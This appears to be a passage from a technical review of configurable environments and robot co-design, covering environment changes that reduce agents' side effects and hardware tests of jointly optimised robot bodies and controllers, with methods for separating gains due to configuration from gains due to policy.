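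In a second simulation, cars drove fast over potholes. The designer could lower the speed limit at a cost of 0.5 per pothole or fill potholes at a cost of 2 each. Lowering the limit always costs the designer less, however many cars use the road, but it slows the cars down. Each square costs a car 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, so on a 40-square route a slack of 25 per cent allows at most ten slow squares. Giving the cars more slack reduced the penalty most effectively. With 10 to 300 cars, changing the roads also removed the need for individual feedback to each car, which Saisubramanian and Zilberstein consider impractical.

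They also asked people whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 valid responses for each setting. About 74 per cent said they would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 64 per cent of those would buy one for $10, which is just under half of all respondents. For self-driving cars, 92.5 per cent said they would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62 per cent of those would pay $50 for it. The sensor changes the car, not the road, so the second result provides little evidence about support for changing roads. In both settings, respondents only stated their intentions and did not have to buy anything.

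The method assumes that the side effects are undesirable but not critical to safety, and that the designer can recognise and measure them. It also involves trying out changes and undoing the ones that fail, which is acceptable when the worst result is a dirty rug. If the robot could rupture a gas pipe, the designer should make each trial change only on the shared map, have the robot plan its route from that map, and move the real furniture once the planned route avoids the pipe.

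## Building the chosen configuration and checking the gain

The Conf-MDP experiments so far took place in simulation, including the TORCS races and Srivastava's joint choice of relay positions and message routes. Researchers in robotics have run physical tests of the same kind of problem, called co-design, in which a robot's body and controller are optimised together. The body corresponds to the racing car, and it counts as environment because it determines what happens when the controller issues a command.

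Even in robotics, most co-design work has stayed in simulation, according to *House of Dextra* (2025), which adds that modelling errors, control noise and manufacturing tolerances compound if both the body and the controller come from the simulator. In *Data-efficient Learning of Morphology and Controller for a Microrobot*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2019) worked on a six-legged robot made on silicon wafers. Each wafer holds five robots and takes four to six weeks to make. They estimated that their method would cut the manufacturing time from 21 months to 4, but they based this on a simulated robot and made no wafers for the experiment.

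Real-robot footage in a paper doesn't always show the new configuration. *Shape Your Body* (2026) ran its walking policy on three real robots, but in their standard form. It did not manufacture the optimised designs.

### Soft robots that crawl

Schaff, Sedal and Walter (2022), in *Soft Robots Learn to Crawl*, did build their designs. Their robot is a disk with eight places where a soft, air-powered leg can attach. The configuration determines which three to six places have legs and which of three pressure regulators inflates each leg. This gives 41,202 designs, or 6,972 if the regulators are treated as interchangeable. The policy sets the three pressures from the design and its last four commands, without any sensor readings.

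In simulation, a single policy learned to control all the designs. The search first drew designs with equal probability, then increasingly favoured those that crawled far, using

p(ω) ∝ exp(βR_ω)

where R_ω is the latest return of design ω, in centimetres crawled. At β = 1, a design that crawls 2 centimetres farther than another is about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn. The algorithm raised β until one design remained.

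The researchers built the five best designs and a four-legged robot designed by an expert, and ran each robot five times for 20 seconds. The best learned robot crawled 2.3 times as far as the expert's. The next three also beat the expert's robot, and the fifth about matched it. The first and fourth came within about 1 centimetre of their simulated distances, but the other three crawled clearly less far than in simulation because their front legs gripped less well.

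By contrast, the simulator underestimated how far the expert's robot would travel. In simulation the robot finished behind the starting line, partly because time ran out in the middle of a step, but the real robot moved forward. A comparison made only in simulation would therefore have exaggerated the learned robots' advantage.

The factor of 2.3 also reflects both a new body and a new way of moving. The expert's robot followed a simple wave of pressures, and the researchers had tuned only the delay between its front and back legs on the real machine. For a longer version of the study, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Co-Optimized Soft Robot Crawlers*, Schaff, Sedal and colleagues also trained one policy for the expert's body alone and another for the winning body alone. Joint optimisation did better in most cases, but they trained each of these policies only once and concede that longer training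 might have improved them.

The jointly optimised robot was fast because of a slipping movement that the policy trained only on that robot's body never learned. Since the bodies were identical, part of the joint method's advantage may come from training one policy across thousands of bodies. Someone who compared the jointly optimised robot only with the expert's robot would have attributed that part to the design.

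### Springs in a robot's knees

In *Learning-based Design and Control for Quadrupedal Robots with Parallel-Elastic Actuators*, Bjelonic, Lee and colleagues (2023) added springs to the knees of the four-legged robot ANYmal. The configuration had four parameters: the knee angle at which the spring is slack, and the two radii and starting angle of an elliptical disc that guides the spring's wire. The researchers trained one policy across the permitted range of configurations and used Bayesian optimisation to choose the spring. They then derived two policies from it, one for the robot with springs and one for the robot without.

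They built one version of the spring mechanism and compared the two robots on real ground.

| Measurement | Without springs | With springs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque cost, six straight walks each | about 12 | about 8 | −33% |
| Highest torque, ten random commands | 73 N m | 52 N m | −29% |
| Distance on one battery charge, one run each | 2,640 m | 3,000 m | +11%, adjusted for charge used |

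The torque cost is the sum of the squared motor torques over time, divided by the robot's weight and the distance walked. It approximates the heat lost in the motors, but the battery also powers the computers and covers other losses, which helps explain why the range rose by much less than 33 per cent. The battery result is also the least certain. If the range had a standard deviation of 5 per cent between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 per cent, so a difference of 11 per cent could be partly chance.

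The simulator also predicted a 33 per cent fall in torque cost, but for a simpler, circular disc, so the agreement is not a direct test of the prediction. In the same simulation, a spring designed by the conventional method of offsetting the robot's weight lowered the cost by only 8 per cent. Nobody built the conventional spring, so the hardware test shows that the optimised spring is better than no spring, but its advantage over the conventional one has been shown only in simulation.

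A reader should also check which quantity improved. In that simulation, the search was maximising the average reward, which differed by only about 1 per cent between the best spring and no spring. The large gain was in one component of the reward.

### A drone and a humanoid

In *Performance-guided Task-specific Optimization for Multirotor Design*, Arza, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to position and tilt the six motors of a small drone. The left side mirrored the right, which left 15 parameters to configure. They trained a new policy for every workable design. In one task, the drone had to fly through as many gates as possible in five seconds, with an occasional gate far to one side. The optimised drone scored 28 per cent higher than a standard flat one and 17 per cent higher than the best of three tilted designs from the literature.

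The team then built the optimised drone, and its flight closely followed the simulated path. But they flew none of the other designs, so both percentages come from simulation. Before the flight, they retrained the policy to smooth the motor commands, which lowered the simulated score from 30.9 to 27.8. With the same smoothing, the best rival scored 24.2, so the lead fell to about 15 per cent.

Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots*, optimised the limb lengths of a humanoid robot, ergoCub, and then its controller. They built one ergoCub and compared it with its predecessor, iCub3. With the same walking commands and control architecture, ergoCub's longest step was 0.35 metres and its quickest took 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.28 metres and 0.8 seconds for iCub3.

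The finished robot weighed 56.7 kilograms, not the 70 assumed in the optimisation, and its legs and torso were a centimetre shorter than designed. The walking test therefore measures the robot as built, including improvements the engineers made during manufacturing.

Sartore and colleagues also measured the strain on a person's lower back when lifting a load. With an empty load, the peak fell from 44 to 25 newton metres when ergoCub helped. The comparison was with a person lifting alone, so it shows that the robot helps, but not that the new limb lengths do. Showing that would require the same test with iCub3.

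None of these four teams formulates its problem as a Conf-MDP. Schaff et al. come closest because they define one MDP per design and maximise the return over both designs and policies, which is the cooperative objective. Bjelonic et al. and Arza et al. solve a problem of the same form by searching over designs and evaluating each with a trained policy. Sartore et al. use mechanical models of the robot and a human partner to optimise first the robot's body and then its controller.

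### Separating the configuration from the policy

A return that rises after joint optimisation may have risen because of the policy alone. The gain that belongs to the configuration is

max over π of J(P\*, π) − max over π of J(P₀, π)

where P₀ is the original configuration and P\* the chosen one. Suppose a novice earns 2 in the low-speed car, and after joint optimisation the driver earns 9 in the high-speed car. Practice in the old car would have raised the return to 6, so the new car accounts for 3 of the 7 points gained. The policy-only test, in which the agent learns in the original environment, prevents the false conclusion that the configuration produced an improvement that practice would have brought anyway.

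A configuration-only test runs the old policy in the new environment. It guards against wrongly concluding that the new configuration can be installed without retraining the agent. The cautious driver, for example, does poorly in the high-speed car.

The real-world tests described above cover these comparisons unevenly:

| Test | Policy only | Configuration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft crawlers | Yes, one training run | No | Yes |
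| ANYmal | Yes | No | Yes |
| ergoCub, walking | No | Approximately, with the same control architecture | No separate test |
| Drone | No | No | Yes |

ANYmal provides the cleanest evidence of a gain from configuration, because both robots had policies from the same source and walked the same course.

Each alternative also needs the same number of training runs, because scores vary by chance and a configuration can look better only because it had more attempts. If the scores from repeated training of one design follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of eight runs will be, on average, about 1.4 above the mean, and the best of 32 about 2.1 above it. Arza and colleagues therefore used the same selection procedure for every design in their final comparison, starting from 32 policies each.

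Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-design is powerful and not free*, add a condition about the size of the policy. They simulated a two-jointed arm reaching for targets among obstacles. The jointly optimised policy receives the arm's two link lengths as extra inputs, which gives its network slightly more weights than the one it is compared with. A gain from a larger network could then be mistaken for a gain from a better arm. To avoid this, they propose giving both networks the same width or, more strictly, the same number of weights. They used equal width in their experiments.

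For one target, joint optimisation reached an error score of about 0.02 within 20 to 30 search rounds, while optimising the controller alone took about 100 rounds to reach 0.03. Across many targets, changing the arm helped most near obstacles and at the edge of its reach. In open space the two methods did about equally well, and in a few places optimising the controller alone worked better. The measured gain therefore depends on how poorly the original configuration suits the task, and a team that starts from a bad configuration can make almost any method look useful.

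### Measuring the real pair

The final policy and configuration should be compared in the real environment with the original configuration and its own best policy, because a gain in simulation may not be a real one. Both need real runs because, with the crawlers, the simulator overestimated the performance of some learned robots and underestimated that of the expert's robot.

The number of runs should depend on how much the results vary. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 and the expected gain is 1, each side needs 32 runs before the gain is twice its standard error. *Tune to Learn* (2026) retrained a robot arm's policy for every setting of its controller gains, which determine how strongly the motors correct errors, and made 30 real runs with each. However, it measured how far the real movements departed from the simulated ones, so a low score means that the simulation was accurate,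 not necessarily that the arm performed well.

It also helps to alternate between the configurations over several days, so that testers don't mistake an effect of the weather for an effect of the configuration. ANYmal, for example, walked its battery test in 31°C weather with springs and in 26°C weather without them.

The team should measure the installed configuration before the runs. Otherwise, it may think it has tested the optimiser's choice when it has tested something else. The measurements reveal settings that were never applied to the machine, as well as smaller departures like ergoCub's missing 13 kilograms. On ANYmal, the wires that set the springs' slack position differed in length from leg to leg, but the robot could cope because Bjelonic and colleagues had trained the policy with such variations.

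### Trying it with other agents

A configuration chosen for one agent may be bad for another. Liao and colleagues took the four best simulated microrobots and swapped their controllers without retraining them. The table shows how much of its return each body lost when it used another's controller instead of its own.

| Controller optimised for | Body 1 | Body 2 | Body 3 | Body 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
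| Body 1 | – | 19% | 7% | 46% |
| Body 2 | 75% | – | 78% | 29% |
| Body 3 | 76% | 13% | – | 56% |
| Body 4 | 88% | 66% | 89% | – |

Body 3 works almost as well with body 1's controller as with its own, but body 1 loses three quarters of its return with body 3's controller. A successful swap in one direction therefore doesn't show that two agents are interchangeable.

Testing with other agents shows whether a configuration is better for everyone who will use it. Suppose a racing team has a second driver who can only drive cautiously. With the high-speed car, the first driver gains 3 per race and the second loses 2, so the team gains on average only if the first driver drives more than 40 per cent of the races. The team would avoid this compromise if each driver could have a separate car.

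The people who work with a robot can also differ from the person it was designed around. Sartore and colleagues chose ergoCub's limb lengths using a model of one person, then tested the robot with two others, one for lifting and one for carrying a load while walking. The benefits persisted, but one person per task is too few to represent a workforce.

### Repeating the test after practice

The exchanged controllers had no chance to adapt, so the microrobot table shows only the immediate loss. Liao and colleagues warn that a search which changes body and controller together can settle on a poor body, because each new body is tested with a controller that still suits the old one. They run 50 controller trials on each body before judging it. Schaff and colleagues acknowledge that their search may discard a good design that takes longer to learn.

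In the earlier refit example, a five-race test would show only the loss while the driver relearns, and a ten-race test would show an average gain of 0.5 per race instead of the lasting gain of 3. Repeating the test once the return has levelled off avoids wrongly concluding that a good configuration has failed.

The agent in the original environment should get the same extra training as the agent in the new configuration. If the original agent is still improving, comparing against its old score will overstate the gain from the new configuration, because some of the improvement would have happened without the change. This matters most when the original policy was trained only briefly, as with the controller-only crawlers.
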